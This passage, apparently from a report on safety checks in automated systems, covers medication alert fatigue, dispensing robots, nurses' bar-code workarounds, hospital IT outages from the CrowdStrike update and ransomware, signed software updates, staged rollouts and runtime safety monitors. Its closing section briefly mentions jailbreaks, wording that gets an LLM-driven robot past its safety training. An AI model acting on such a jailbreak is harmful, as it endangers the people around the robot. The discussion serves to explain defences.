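An excessive-dose alert is the automatic check best suited to catching a wrong order, because it compares the order with an outside reference, such as the drug's usual dose range. In San Francisco the alert worked, but the resident ignored it because alerts were so often irrelevant.

Clinicians call this alert fatigue. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* cites a 2014 study in which the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds produced more than two million alerts in a month, or about 1,000 per bed per day. The site gives a figure of 187 per patient per day, which doesn't match that total and may count only audible alarms. Most of those alerts weren't about drug orders, but doctors in a primary care study also received more than 100 alerts a day. A doctor quoted in EyeWorld had to justify overriding one recurring message and always typed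 "Benefit outweighs risk". Another, who used the same antibiotic eye drops for almost all his cataract patients, worried that he would one day miss a real allergy because he was used to clicking past irrelevant warnings.

Doctors could override 96% of alerts without making a mistake, if all of those alerts were irrelevant. The override rate doesn't show whether the 4% they accepted included the alerts about dangerous orders, and EyeWorld quotes AHRQ as saying that few studies have measured the harm from alert fatigue. Medication error reports may not measure it well. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, Wachter mentioned a study of about 100,000 such reports that attributed 6% to technology. He thought this was probably too low, because people who report an error after someone ignored an alert may not blame the computer that had shown 57 other alerts that day.

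Patients have died after staff ignored warnings about doses. In a case from CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a woman's medication list showed 0.0625 for the heart drug digoxin but gave no unit. By the time she reached a rehabilitation facility, the dose had become ten times too high. The computer there accepted only micrograms, so a resident correctly converted the wrong figure and ordered 625 micrograms instead of 62. The pharmacist overrode a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose and did not call the doctor, although hospital policy required it. A nurse then copied the dose onto the administration record and gave the drug.

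A two-year-old boy died in 2024 from an overdose of potassium phosphate after a hospital missed a decimal point, according to Gupta (2026), a physician at Johns Hopkins Medicine. MDLinx's *Child dies from overdose due to medical error*, which appears to describe the same death, cites reports that the pharmacy system flagged the dose but nobody intervened.

One remedy is to show fewer alerts. Michael Boland's eye institute at Johns Hopkins has worked on this for more than a decade and turns on an alert only for a compelling reason. Another is to make the most serious alerts harder to dismiss. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a children's ordering system that required doctors to type an out-of-range dose a second time. Its designers preferred this to an "OK" button, which a doctor can click without reading the alert, and to a box asking for a reason, because a doctor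 may have a good reason for an unusual dose and still mistype it.

Typing the dose twice would catch a slip such as 1,600 for 160. It might not have helped in San Francisco, where the resident typed the number she meant and would presumably have typed 160 again. The system would have had to prompt her for the total, 6,176 mg, or for the number of tablets. A reader of Rough Type proposed a similar message, with the recommended number of tablets, one, next to the requested 39, which would have let her see at a glance the size of the order that was unclear from the unit.

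### The right order and the wrong drug

The opposite error starts with a correct order. Someone loads the wrong drug into a machine, or the machine puts the wrong label on a package, and the patient gets something the doctor did not order.

Bar-code scanning can also miss a mislabeled package, because the scanner reads the label and not the pill. If a package labeled as one drug contains another, the bedside scan will still match. The scan also does not test whether the order suits the patient.

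A machine can also repeat such a mistake. A pouch-packing machine takes tablets from containers that staff refill and drops those a patient needs at a given time into a printed plastic pouch. If someone puts the wrong drug in a container, every pouch filled from it is wrong until someone notices. If 100 patients each take one tablet a day from that container, the machine packs 100 wrong doses on the first day. A person who filled the same orders by hand and made an independent mistake once in 1,000 doses would make one every ten days.

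Staff can guard against this by scanning the stock bottle and the container at each refill. The scan shows whether the bottle's label matches the drug assigned to the container, but it won't detect a mislabeled bottle or a technician who scans one bottle and pours from another. Someone who knows what the tablets look like might catch either mistake, which is a reason to have a person inspect a few finished pouches after every refill.

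Reported rates of dispensing errors depend heavily on how the errors are counted. *Statistical process control within the Six Sigma DMAIC framework*, a 2026 Saudi case study, cites a review of 15 studies in hospital pharmacies in which error rates ran from 0.015% to 33.5%, a more than 2,000-fold difference. A gap that wide must come largely from differences in what the studies counted as an error and how hard they looked, though some pharmacies are surely better than others. A rate for robots in one hospital is therefore hard to compare with a rate for people in another. Comparing the same pharmacy before and after it installs a robot is more useful.

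Few such comparisons exist. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran one at a 2,202-bed Taiwanese hospital, but in *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* they still described the real-world evidence on dispensing errors as limited. *Effectiveness of Pharmacy Automation Systems Versus Traditional Systems in Hospital Settings*, a 2025 systematic review, includes an observational study at two Saudi hospitals that found fewer medication errors with automated dispensing. Other studies in the review add little on this question because they measured outcomes such as cost savings and how well records of controlled drugs matched the stock.

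The clearest figures come from a 2022 Japanese study summarised in *Artificial intelligence in the field of pharmacy practice*. It followed one group of prescriptions before dispensing robots were introduced and another group afterwards.

| | Before the robots | After the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 158,548 | 114,111 |
| Errors that staff caught | 324 (0.204%) | 50 (0.044%) |
| Errors that staff did not prevent | 24 (0.015%) | 2 (0.002%) |
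| Median time per prescription | 60 seconds | 23 seconds |

Wrong drugs and wrong strengths, the most dangerous errors, fell almost to zero. The later rate is based on only two errors, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the later rate would be about 0.006%, less than half the earlier one. The robots were not the only cause, because the pharmacists also began sharing the work with support staff.

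This is strong evidence about ordinary errors, but like the robotaxis' crash rates, it can't rule out a rare failure that affects many people at once. If one wrongly filled container had reached 200 patients during the later period, the rate of unprevented errors would have been 0.18%, about 12 times as high as before the robots were introduced. A study of 114,111 prescriptions could easily miss an event that happens once in several years. To estimate that risk, pharmacies would have to report how many patients each loading mistake affected, not only how many doses went wrong.

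The same gap exists for robots that mix cancer drugs for injection. *Evaluation of Robotic Systems on Cytotoxic Drug Preparation* describes one study in which 0.9% of the robot's preparations failed, compared with 12.5% of those made by hand. But of the seven studies in that review that measured accuracy, only two compared the robot with people. The other five had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the robot was an improvement.

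### What bar-code scanning prevents

The best-known test of bedside scanning also made a before-and-after comparison. In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010) studied a 735-bed academic hospital in Boston as it introduced scanners linked to an electronic medication record. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on wards with and without the system. Clinicians then judged which errors could have harmed the patient.

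| | Without scanning | With scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Administration errors other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors other than timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying orders | 6.1% | 0% |

Scanning therefore prevented about 47 errors in every 1,000 doses, and 15 of those errors could have done harm. Doses given too early or too late also became 27% less common, but the potential harm from them did not change significantly.

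Copying errors disappeared, so the system can prevent some errors in the instructions nurses follow. When nurses copied doctors' orders by hand onto paper lists, some lists were wrong even when the order was right. The electronic system sends the order straight to the bedside without copying. It also sends orders that were wrong from the start, which is how 38½ tablets reached a ward without anyone rewriting the figure. A nurse copying that order by hand might have questioned the number, though the nurse who copied the digoxin order did not.

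The trial was not randomised, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the improvement. Chang, reviewing it for The Hospitalist, added that the hospital already had computerised ordering and bar codes in its pharmacy, so the results might not apply to hospitals without them. The trial also compared wards that adopted the system early with wards that adopted it late, and it counted potential harm instead of injuries. These limitations are good reasons to doubt that another hospital would get exactly a 41% reduction, but weaker reasons to doubt that scanning works, since the effect was large, appeared in several types of error, and has a plausible mechanism.

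The error rates probably also leave out most wrong orders. If the observers compared each dose with the order, as observers in such studies usually do, they would have recorded no error when a nurse gave 39 tablets on an order for 39.

Scanning is better suited to catching the error in a fatal case described by AHRQ PSNet. A doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of the seizure drug phenytoin, which required four vials. The nurse read the order as 8,000 mg and took 32 vials from three dispensing machines. The patient died minutes after the infusion. An audit of the pharmacy system later found the withdrawals, but apparently no system had checked their total against the order while the nurse was still collecting vials. A scanner that counted each vial would have flagged the fifth. The dispensing machines could have caught the error earlier, but only if they shared a running total, because no single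 machine had released all 32 vials.

Wachter, whose book did much to publicise the overdose, told AHRQ PSNet that he would not go to a hospital without bar-coding. The Boston results support him, since they cover the mix-ups that hospitals make every day, which are much more common than errors like the one at UCSF.

### How nurses get round the scanner

Scanning protects a patient only if the nurse scans the right things at the right time. Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 by watching nurses, interviewing staff, attending meetings and analysing computer logs. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause for them.

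Some workarounds defeat the check that a drug is going to the right patient. Nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband codes on door frames and carts, or carried them on belt rings, so they could scan a code without disturbing a sleeping patient. A nurse could then scan the right code and give the drug to the wrong person. Other nurses left the computer cart in the corridor because it did not fit in the room, so they could not see its warning from the bedside.

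Other workarounds defeat the check on the drug. A nurse with four packages for one dose might scan the same package four times. If one of the others contained a different strength or a similar-looking drug, the computer would still record four correct packages. This matters for machine-packed doses because the scan is supposed to catch a single wrong package in an otherwise correct set.

Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy, describes an even clearer example in *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021). The first time its author watched a nurse use a new scanning system, the label was smudged, so the nurse copied a label from the ordering system and scanned that instead. The scan therefore compared the order with itself and would have shown a match whatever was in the package.

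In December 2005, nurses at four of the hospitals gave 31,772 of 307,698 recorded doses (10.3%) without a confirming scan of the drug, according to the hospitals' logs. They also overrode the check on the patient's identity in 4.2% of cases. Most of these overrides were probably not errors. A label might be torn, or the pharmacy might have sent two 20 mg tablets for an order that the scanner would match only to one 40 mg tablet. In the second case, the nurse had to override the computer to give the correct dose.

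A scanner that rejects correct doses causes the same problem as an alert that is usually irrelevant. If one dose in ten needs an override and one in 1,000 is wrong (the second figure is invented), a nurse who gives 50 doses a shift will override the scanner five times per shift but see a wrong dose only once every 20 shifts. Over those 20 shifts, she will override it about 100 times, nearly always correctly. Labels that scan and a record that accepts two 20 mg tablets as a 40 mg dose would probably help more than telling her to be more careful.

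Hospitals have had years to improve their scanners since Koppel and colleagues collected their data, and the Boston results show that a bar-code system can prevent many errors even if nurses sometimes bypass it. But according to Patient Safety Solutions, a Norwegian team led by Mulac still found widespread problems with bar-code scanning in 2021.

A packing robot could reduce the workarounds by printing clean, uniform labels, which would remove one of the most common reasons for an override. But if its printer smudged every label one morning, or the wireless network failed, nurses on every ward would have to give drugs without a working scan. They would lose their protection against ordinary mix-ups while the pharmacy was finding out what had gone wrong with its machine.

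## When a hospital's automated drug supply goes down

If a scanner fails, a nurse can still read the label on a package, but only if the drug has reached the ward. Many hospitals rely on two kinds of machine to supply drugs to wards. Automated dispensing cabinets store the drugs a ward uses most. Pneumatic tubes use air to move canisters of medicines, blood and laboratory samples between departments, as ITPro's *PwnedPiper flaws threaten infrastructure of 80% of US hospitals* describes. Both usually depend on the hospital's computer network, so one bad update or one intruder can stop them on many wards at once.

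### Keys, paper and runners

A nurse normally logs in to the cabinet and chooses a patient and a drug. The cabinet unlocks the right drawer and records what the nurse takes, and the pharmacy uses that record to restock the cabinet. Cabinets linked to pharmacy systems have cut the time to fetch a drug by 25% and dispensing errors by 32%, according to *Digital Health Revolution in Saudi Arabia*.

If only the network link fails, a cabinet can often keep working from its last copy of the orders. Staff can also switch it to an override mode, which lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. If the cabinet's own computer crashes, someone has to unlock the cabinet with a metal key. Nurses then have to find the right package among similar ones and write down what they take. The pharmacy can no longer see stock levels, so a drug may run out without warning unless someone counts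 the stock in person.

When a hospital's pneumatic tubes stop working, staff carry the drugs by hand. This works fairly well for routine doses, because the pharmacy knows hours ahead what each ward needs. The first dose of a new drug is harder to deliver on time. Suppose a runner visits each ward once an hour, collects paper orders and brings the drugs on the next round. A new order would wait half an hour on average for the runner, and the drug would arrive an hour after that. A patient with a severe infection can't wait 90 minutes for an antibiotic, so staff have to phone or fax urgent orders and make a separate trip to deliver them.

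### A faulty security update, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which is meant to protect computers from intruders, crashed millions of Windows computers. "This is not a security incident or cyberattack," the company wrote in a statement relayed by the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024).

Marjorie Bessel, chief clinical officer of the Phoenix-based hospital group Banner Health, told Becker's Hospital Review that the group lost its tube stations and all its pharmacy systems in an outage. Security alarms also failed. Banner restored its systems about 16 hours after discovering the outage. It kept its outpatient sites closed that day, and operations took place three or four hours late.

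Hospital staff can send orders to the pharmacy electronically or on paper by pneumatic tube, so they can still order drugs if only one system fails. Banner lost both in what looks like a common-cause failure, presumably because the computers behind them ran the same security software.

CrowdStrike issued a fix that morning, but staff had to repair each crashed computer by hand. At Duke University Health System in North Carolina, 18,000 computers had crashed, and each took five to eight minutes to repair. That is 1,500 to 2,400 hours of work, or 15 to 24 hours each for 100 people. Duke trained more than 100 IT staff to do it and marked the most important machines with yellow sticky notes. Another 22,000 computers had received the update but not yet restarted, and Duke told staff to leave them running. Its chief digital officer, Jeffrey Ferranti, said patient care was not affected and asked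 why CrowdStrike had not tried the update on a smaller group first.

### How many hospitals the update disrupted

The best published measurement comes from scans of hospital networks from the outside. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). They were already scanning the networks for signs of ransomware attacks, so they had data from before the CrowdStrike update.

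Every three hours, the team counted how many of a hospital's internet addresses responded, and it flagged the hospital if the count differed from the previous two weeks' level by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, it also contacted the interfaces that hospitals use to share electronic records. These interfaces had averaged six failures a day before the update but failed 128 times on 19 July, so chance can explain very few of the 128.

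The address scans are weaker evidence. Only the scans identified 460 of the 759 hospitals, and the paper gives no comparable daily count for the scans. If the number of responding addresses followed a bell curve, about 2% of hospitals, or roughly 50, would fall far enough below their usual level to be counted in any one round by chance. Some of the 460 drops may therefore be unrelated to CrowdStrike, though probably not most.

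Tully and colleagues also tried to identify 1,098 services that had failed. They classed 239 (21.8%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing records and scans and for monitoring unborn babies. Another 631 either could not be identified or were irrelevant to patients' care, such as donation pages. Most services recovered within six hours, but 7.8% were out for more than 48 hours.

The 34% is the share of hospitals where the scans detected any disruption, which could be a single failed website, so it does not estimate how many hospitals lost their drug supply. A drug cabinet or tube station behind a firewall could fail without the scans detecting it, and none of the examples in the paper is a drug cabinet. All the hospitals used Epic's electronic records, so the share may have been different elsewhere. The scans also could not show whether staff found a way round a failure or whether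 a patient came to harm.

### Ransomware and weeks on paper

In a ransomware attack, intruders typically lock or steal a hospital's data and demand payment. They disable some systems, and the hospital often shuts down many more to stop the intrusion from spreading. The shutdown can cut off a drug cabinet that the intruders never reached.

*Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes an attack on an American hospital network on 28 October 2020. An employee opened a personal email from a legitimate organisation that had been hacked, and malware then encrypted more than 1,300 servers. IT staff quickly shut off all network access. The hospital lost its electronic medical records, telephones, internet and email. The attackers left contact details but did not name a ransom.

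The article does not name the network, but the date and the number of servers match the attack on the University of Vermont's hospitals. The hospitals' laboratories worked without their usual computer systems for 25 days. At the cancer centre, visits for chemotherapy and other drugs given by drip initially fell by 63%, and outpatient visits as a whole fell by 41%. These figures come from a study by Ades and colleagues, one of 59 in a review by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*.

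The fall in visits measures lost treatment but not harm, since some patients may have had their infusions elsewhere or a few days late without ill effect. But improvising with cancer drugs is risky, because the right dose can depend on blood tests and on what the patient has already received. Straw and colleagues report that some clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory after attacks disabled their cloud-based systems. One cancer service rationed chemotherapy, giving priority to patients with organs at risk or worsening pain.

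The review also documents outages of Pyxis drug cabinets, a widely used brand, which were among the problems that disrupted operating theatres. Tube failures delayed the testing of samples. The review does not report how many cabinets stopped or for how long.

Signature Healthcare in Massachusetts discovered an intrusion on 6 April 2026. Four days later, its retail pharmacies were open for advice but could not fill prescriptions, and ambulances were still going to other hospitals, according to *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare* (Hughes, 2026). The company expected to work on paper for another two weeks. A ransomware group called Anubis reportedly claimed responsibility, but Signature had not confirmed this.

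In February 2026, a ransomware attack led the University of Mississippi Medical Center to close all 35 of its clinics and cancel chemotherapy appointments, though its hospitals and emergency departments stayed open (KIOS, *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack*, 2026). That October, a cyberattack forced a hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, to divert critical patients and replace its computers and network (DysruptionHub, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*, 2026).

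These reports mention prescriptions, records and appointments, but not dispensing cabinets. Reporters may not have asked about the cabinets, since a hospital that has lost all its computers has more obvious problems to describe. It is unclear how often cabinets failed in these attacks.

### Nine flaws in a tube system

Intruders could also attack the tubes directly. In 2021, researchers at the security company Armis found nine vulnerabilities in the control panels of Swisslog Healthcare's Translogic tube system. H-ISAC's *Armis Discovers 9 Vulnerabilities in Infrastructure Used by 80% of Major Hospitals* (2021) reports that the flaws allowed a complete takeover of the panels that run all current Translogic stations. An intruder could then have stopped deliveries of drugs and blood. No known attack has used the flaws.

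H-ISAC, through which health organisations share security warnings, reported that the system was used in more than 3,000 hospitals worldwide and over 80% of those in North America. These figures are hard to reconcile if the 80% covers hospitals of every size, because the United States alone has about 6,000. It more plausibly refers to the "major hospitals" in the alert's title.

Armis told Swisslog about the flaws in May 2021 and published them in August. Dark Reading's *Multiple Zero-Day Flaws Discovered in Popular Hospital Pneumatic Tube System* quotes Swisslog as saying that an attacker would first have to get into a hospital's secure network and then find a way to the panel. As with the TUG robots, an attacker would have to take over hospitals one at a time. Each hospital is still at risk, though, because ransomware gangs have repeatedly broken into hospital networks.

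Swisslog released updates for most of the flaws, but at first had only temporary protective steps for one. CISA urged hospitals to install the updates. Each hospital had to do this itself, so the repair probably spread much more slowly than the CrowdStrike fault, which spread within hours because the update reached computers automatically.

### How well paper works

The CrowdStrike update also hit Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, where paper worked as a backup for the day. Nurses filled in medication orders by hand and faxed them to the pharmacy, and doctors, nurses and other staff helped deliver the drugs. Mike Tomasetti, a nurse manager, had taken part in a hospital-wide exercise within the previous year and had a box of forms ready, but most of the junior doctors and nurses around him had never used them. *How Penn Medicine teams stepped up when computers went down* (Sashin,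 2024) reports that most key systems were back by evening. The article is the hospital's own account, written to praise its staff, so it may leave out mistakes.

A cyberattack in July 2025 disabled electronic prescribing at AMEOS St. Josef, a psychiatric hospital in Oberhausen, Germany. In *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack*, Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues (2026) reviewed the prescriptions of 250 inpatients, covering two weekends of paper prescribing and the month that followed. They found two minor copying errors, both involving painkillers or similar drugs, and no harm to patients.

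They conclude that paper was a safe and effective fallback, but a sample of 250 patients is too small to establish that. Even if none of them suffered a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about one patient in 80. A review of prescriptions also can't detect cases where the order was correct but a nurse gave the wrong drug. The results may not apply to intensive care units, where computers often calculate doses and staff adjust them from hour to hour.

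After a cyberattack on the American hospital group CommonSpirit in 2022, a child allegedly received five times the intended dose of a medicine. Staff who miss an allergy when a patient arrives are also unlikely to discover it later on the ward, according to a study in Straw and colleagues' review. In *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, clinicians described chaos when prescribing moved to paper at night, with nobody clearly in charge. They suggested keeping emergency bags and instruction cards on the wards, as hospitals do for other major incidents.

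The university hospital in Ulm, Germany, rehearsed a ransomware attack on 17 May 2022, and its pharmacy took part. Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues describe the eight months of preparation in *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (2023). They found a written plan for a computer failure in only one of 60 units, but by the end all 37 ordinary wards had one. The hospital assigned staff to walk a fixed route at set times, carrying paper orders and results between departments. Student nurses would help with the writing.

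The pharmacy's picking and production lines could probably have kept running in part, because they did not use Windows or were well separated from the main network, but they would have had trouble getting orders. The blood bank, which still worked mostly on paper, coped best. Pfenninger and colleagues consider the preparation more valuable than the exercise, and the number of missing plans supports that view.

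The exercise compressed 72 simulated hours into three real ones, so it could not test whether tired staff make more mistakes or whether the runners can keep up on the tenth day. Hospitals that have to work without their systems after a successful attack do so for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. That is more than eight times as long as the simulated outage.

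### When patients have to go elsewhere

Pfenninger and colleagues estimate that departments without computers could do only a quarter to a third of their normal work. Postponing planned treatment frees some capacity, but often not enough. In a hypothetical hospital where 40% of the work can wait and staff can still do a third of the total, about 27% has to go elsewhere. Ambulances then take patients to nearby hospitals whose cabinets and tubes still work.

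There is sound evidence that a ransomware attack on one hospital puts pressure on its neighbours. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) found more ambulance arrivals, longer waits and more patients leaving early at emergency departments next to a hospital system under attack. In a separate study, Abouk and Powell found that emergency visits temporarily fell at hospitals hit by ransomware, while visits and admissions rose at others nearby.

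The evidence on deaths is less certain. Pham and colleagues studied people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and who were taken to hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack, according to Straw and colleagues. One survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the group treated during the attack may have been very small. Those patients may also have been sicker to begin with.

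Neprash and colleagues looked at many more attacks, using records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They estimated that deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% while systems were down, and that attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

Two other studies found no increase in deaths. Zhao and colleagues compared whole years with and without an attack at one hospital, which could easily miss a short-lived effect, because a 35% rise in deaths for three weeks would raise the year's total by only 2%. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* studied a 2017 attack that led five English hospitals to divert emergency patients. It called deaths a crude measure of harm, and the disruption lasted only about a week. Neprash and colleagues' estimate is more informative because it focuses on the period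 when systems were down.

None of these studies separates the effect of a failed drug supply from that of missing laboratory results, scans or records. Hospitals could do so by recording how long patients waited for first doses before and during an outage. But staff usually report errors through the same computers the attack has disabled, so they would need to keep those records on paper too.

Diverting patients is more dangerous when the next hospital is far away. In another study, Neprash and colleagues found that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times as far from rural hospitals hit by ransomware as from urban ones. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association told Lyngaas (2026), in *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*, that the nearest alternative may be more than 100 miles (160 km) away. A rural hospital may therefore have to keep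 treating emergencies with keys, paper and runners when a city hospital in the same position would send the patients elsewhere.

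## Checks that stand between a bad command and a moving machine

The CrowdStrike update that crashed hospital computers in July 2024 came from the right company over the right channel, so it would have passed a check on its origin. A trial on a few hundred computers would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The Polish trains stopped by false radio commands did need a check on the sender, but they had none.

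No single check catches both hijackings and malfunctions. Fleet operators can check who sent new software, try it on a few machines first, and monitor each machine as it moves. For robots that take orders in plain language, they can also check the plan before the robot carries it out.

### Two keys for one update

A digital signature lets a machine check where a file came from. The maker signs the file with a secret key, and the machine tests the signature with a matching public key. Changing even one character of the file makes the signature invalid. This protection fails if someone steals the secret key, because the thief can then sign any file.

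Uptane, a design for car software updates, divides the signing between two servers with different keys. Earlier systems had forced carmakers to choose between tailoring updates to each car and withstanding a break-in, according to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017). With Uptane, an update goes through four steps:

1. The car's main update computer sends the car's identification number to the first server, the director.
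2. The director works out which software each of the car's control units should have and signs instructions for them, as *ASSURED* (2018) describes.
3. The second server, the image repository, supplies a signed list of all the software that the maker has approved.
4. A control unit installs the file only if it matches both the instructions and the list.

The director's key has to be online because the director signs new instructions for every car. The maker needs the image repository's key only when it approves new software, so it can keep that key offline, for example on a device in a safe. To install malicious software on a car, a thief would need both keys, the image repository's to add the software to the approved list and the director's to order the car to install it. With only the director's key, a thief could still order cars to install software that is already on the list.

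If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year (an invented figure) and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing both that year would be one in 10,000. The benefit disappears if one administrator holds both keys and falls for a phishing email. *ScalOTA* (2023), a related design, assumes that an attacker can't take over both servers at once.

A car's simplest control units have weaker protection. Some can check only one signature, the director's, and according to Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0*, such a unit has no truly secure way to cancel a stolen key. An intruder who has that key and can send messages on the car's internal network may need nothing else. Uptane also warns that units without a reliable clock may miss the newest updates, because a clock that runs far ahead makes valid instructions look expired. The 2019 survey *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected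 Vehicles* cites two studies that found Uptane vulnerable to rollback, in which an attacker gets a car to reinstall an old software version with known flaws.

A signature shows who approved the software, not whether the software is any good. Similarly, the bar-code scan in San Francisco showed only that the tablets matched the order. Waymo's school bus defect presumably reached its cars in a properly signed release, and if Newag did write locks into its trains, they would have carried Newag's own signature. Uptane covers only software, so live orders such as "go to the third floor" need a separate check on the sender, which Aethon's TUG hospital robots lacked.

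### Ten cars first

In a staged release, the operator sends new software to a few machines, waits, and continues only if they keep working. Uptane's director already selects software for each car by its identification number, so it could send a new version to a few cars first. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, a first stage of 1% would expose ten to a faulty update.

Staged rollout works very well against a fault that appears immediately. If the faulty CrowdStrike update had gone to 1% of Duke University Health System's computers first, the repair would have taken 15 to 24 hours of work instead of 1,500 to 2,400. A team of three or four could have finished it in less than a day.

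The ten cars are much less likely to reveal a rare fault or one that needs a trigger. With invented fault rates, a one-week trial gives these results:

| Fault in the new version | Chance that ten cars reveal it in a week | Effect on all 1,000 cars if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Every car stops when it starts up | Practically certain | None, because the trial catches it |
| One car in 100 stops each day | 51% | About ten stops a day |
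| One car in 1,000 stops each day | 7% | About one stop a day |
| Cars stop in a blackout, which happens every two years | 1% | Every car in the blackout stops at once |
| Cars stop on a date next month | 0% | Every car stops on the same day |

A larger or longer trial helps find rare faults because it adds hours of driving. But adding cars does not help find a fault triggered by a blackout if no blackout occurs during the trial, and a trial cannot expose a fault that first appears after it ends. The trial therefore misses some of the faults most dangerous to a fleet, those that a shared condition triggers in every car.

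Even without such a trigger, the wait could be long, as Waymo's school bus defect shows. The 19 illegal passes known in Texas, spread over about 3,000 cars and up to 89 days, work out to one per 14,000 car-days. At that rate, a trial with 30 cars would take more than a year to produce one. The count covered only Texas and was surely incomplete, but even if the true number was ten times higher, the trial would need about seven weeks.

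A small trial also can't reveal a problem that depends on the number of machines. For example, confirmation requests from ten cars at dark traffic lights would not have overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

Engineers can partly make up for this by creating the trigger themselves. They can set a test car's clock to next year, cut its connection, or simulate a district with every car in it and no working traffic lights. Such tests find only faults that somebody thought to test for. Thales, for instance, had not anticipated the order of failures that led to the train collision at Joo Koon.

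Staging also leaves cars exposed for longer when the update repairs a security flaw. While ten cars try the repair, the other 990 remain open to attack, and an attacker who studies the new version may learn what was wrong with the old one. An operator might reasonably wait a week before sending a new driving feature to the whole fleet, but only an hour for an urgent security fix. The operator also needs a way to restore the previous version if the trial goes badly. Cars that refuse old software, to stop attackers from reinstalling versions with known flaws, would reject the last good version unless the maker signed it again as a new release.

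### Taking over while there is still room to stop

Software that has passed both checks may still make a mistake on the road. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, limits the damage by running two controllers. The complex one drives and may use machine learning that nobody can fully verify. The simple one can do little more than keep the machine safe, but engineers can prove that it works. A monitor triggers the switch from the complex controller to the simple one.

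The monitor has to act before the danger is obvious. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A state is recoverable only if the simple controller could take over at that moment and keep the machine safe from then on.

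For a car that approaches a stopped truck, the boundary of the recoverable states is the stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes work, and a the rate of braking. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car travels 7.5 metres before it starts to slow down and 18.75 metres while braking. The total is 26.25 metres, so the monitor must hand over while the truck is at least that far away. If the monitor waits until the truck is 20 metres away, the car hits the truck at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).

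The monitor needs a margin. If it checks ten times a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor should act at 27.75 metres. Road conditions matter even more, because on a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the car needs 45 metres. If a monitor set for a dry road acted at 26.25 metres, the car would hit the truck at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h), even though the monitor had followed its formula exactly.

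Always assuming the worst road degrades performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that, in general, overestimating the recoverable region is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the monitor switch too early. The paper proposes computing the region while the machine is running, based on its current circumstances.

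The best evidence for this kind of monitor comes from fighter jets. When the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

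In testing that ended in 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 560 recoveries. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since entering service in September 2014. Few safety monitors can show real rescues. But the ground doesn't move and the air above it is usually empty, so a safe manoeuvre is much easier to define for a jet than for a self-driving taxi.

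For cars, the evidence is from simulation. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) made a simulated car's driving software miss a parked obstacle, then compared two monitors that use a simpler, verifiable method to detect obstacles. The older monitor brakes for anything nearby. The new one also uses the driving software's lane detection, so it can release the throttle instead of braking if the obstacle is in the next lane.

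| Ten runs of each test | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Trips completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 | 10 |
| Older monitor | 0 | 1 |
| New monitor | 0 | 7 |

Both monitors prevented every collision, and the new one avoided most of the needless stops. But the tests were ten repeats of two simple scenes with no other traffic. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still. It also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, as Bansal and colleagues note, but it would not cover a cyclist crossing the road.

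### Checking a plan that a language model wrote

Some robots now use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn an instruction into a list of actions. This makes them easier to direct but also easier to misuse. In a jailbreak, an attacker finds wording that bypasses the model's safety training. If an authorised user asks a hospital robot to park in front of an emergency exit, signatures and braking monitors don't help much, because the robot can drive there safely.

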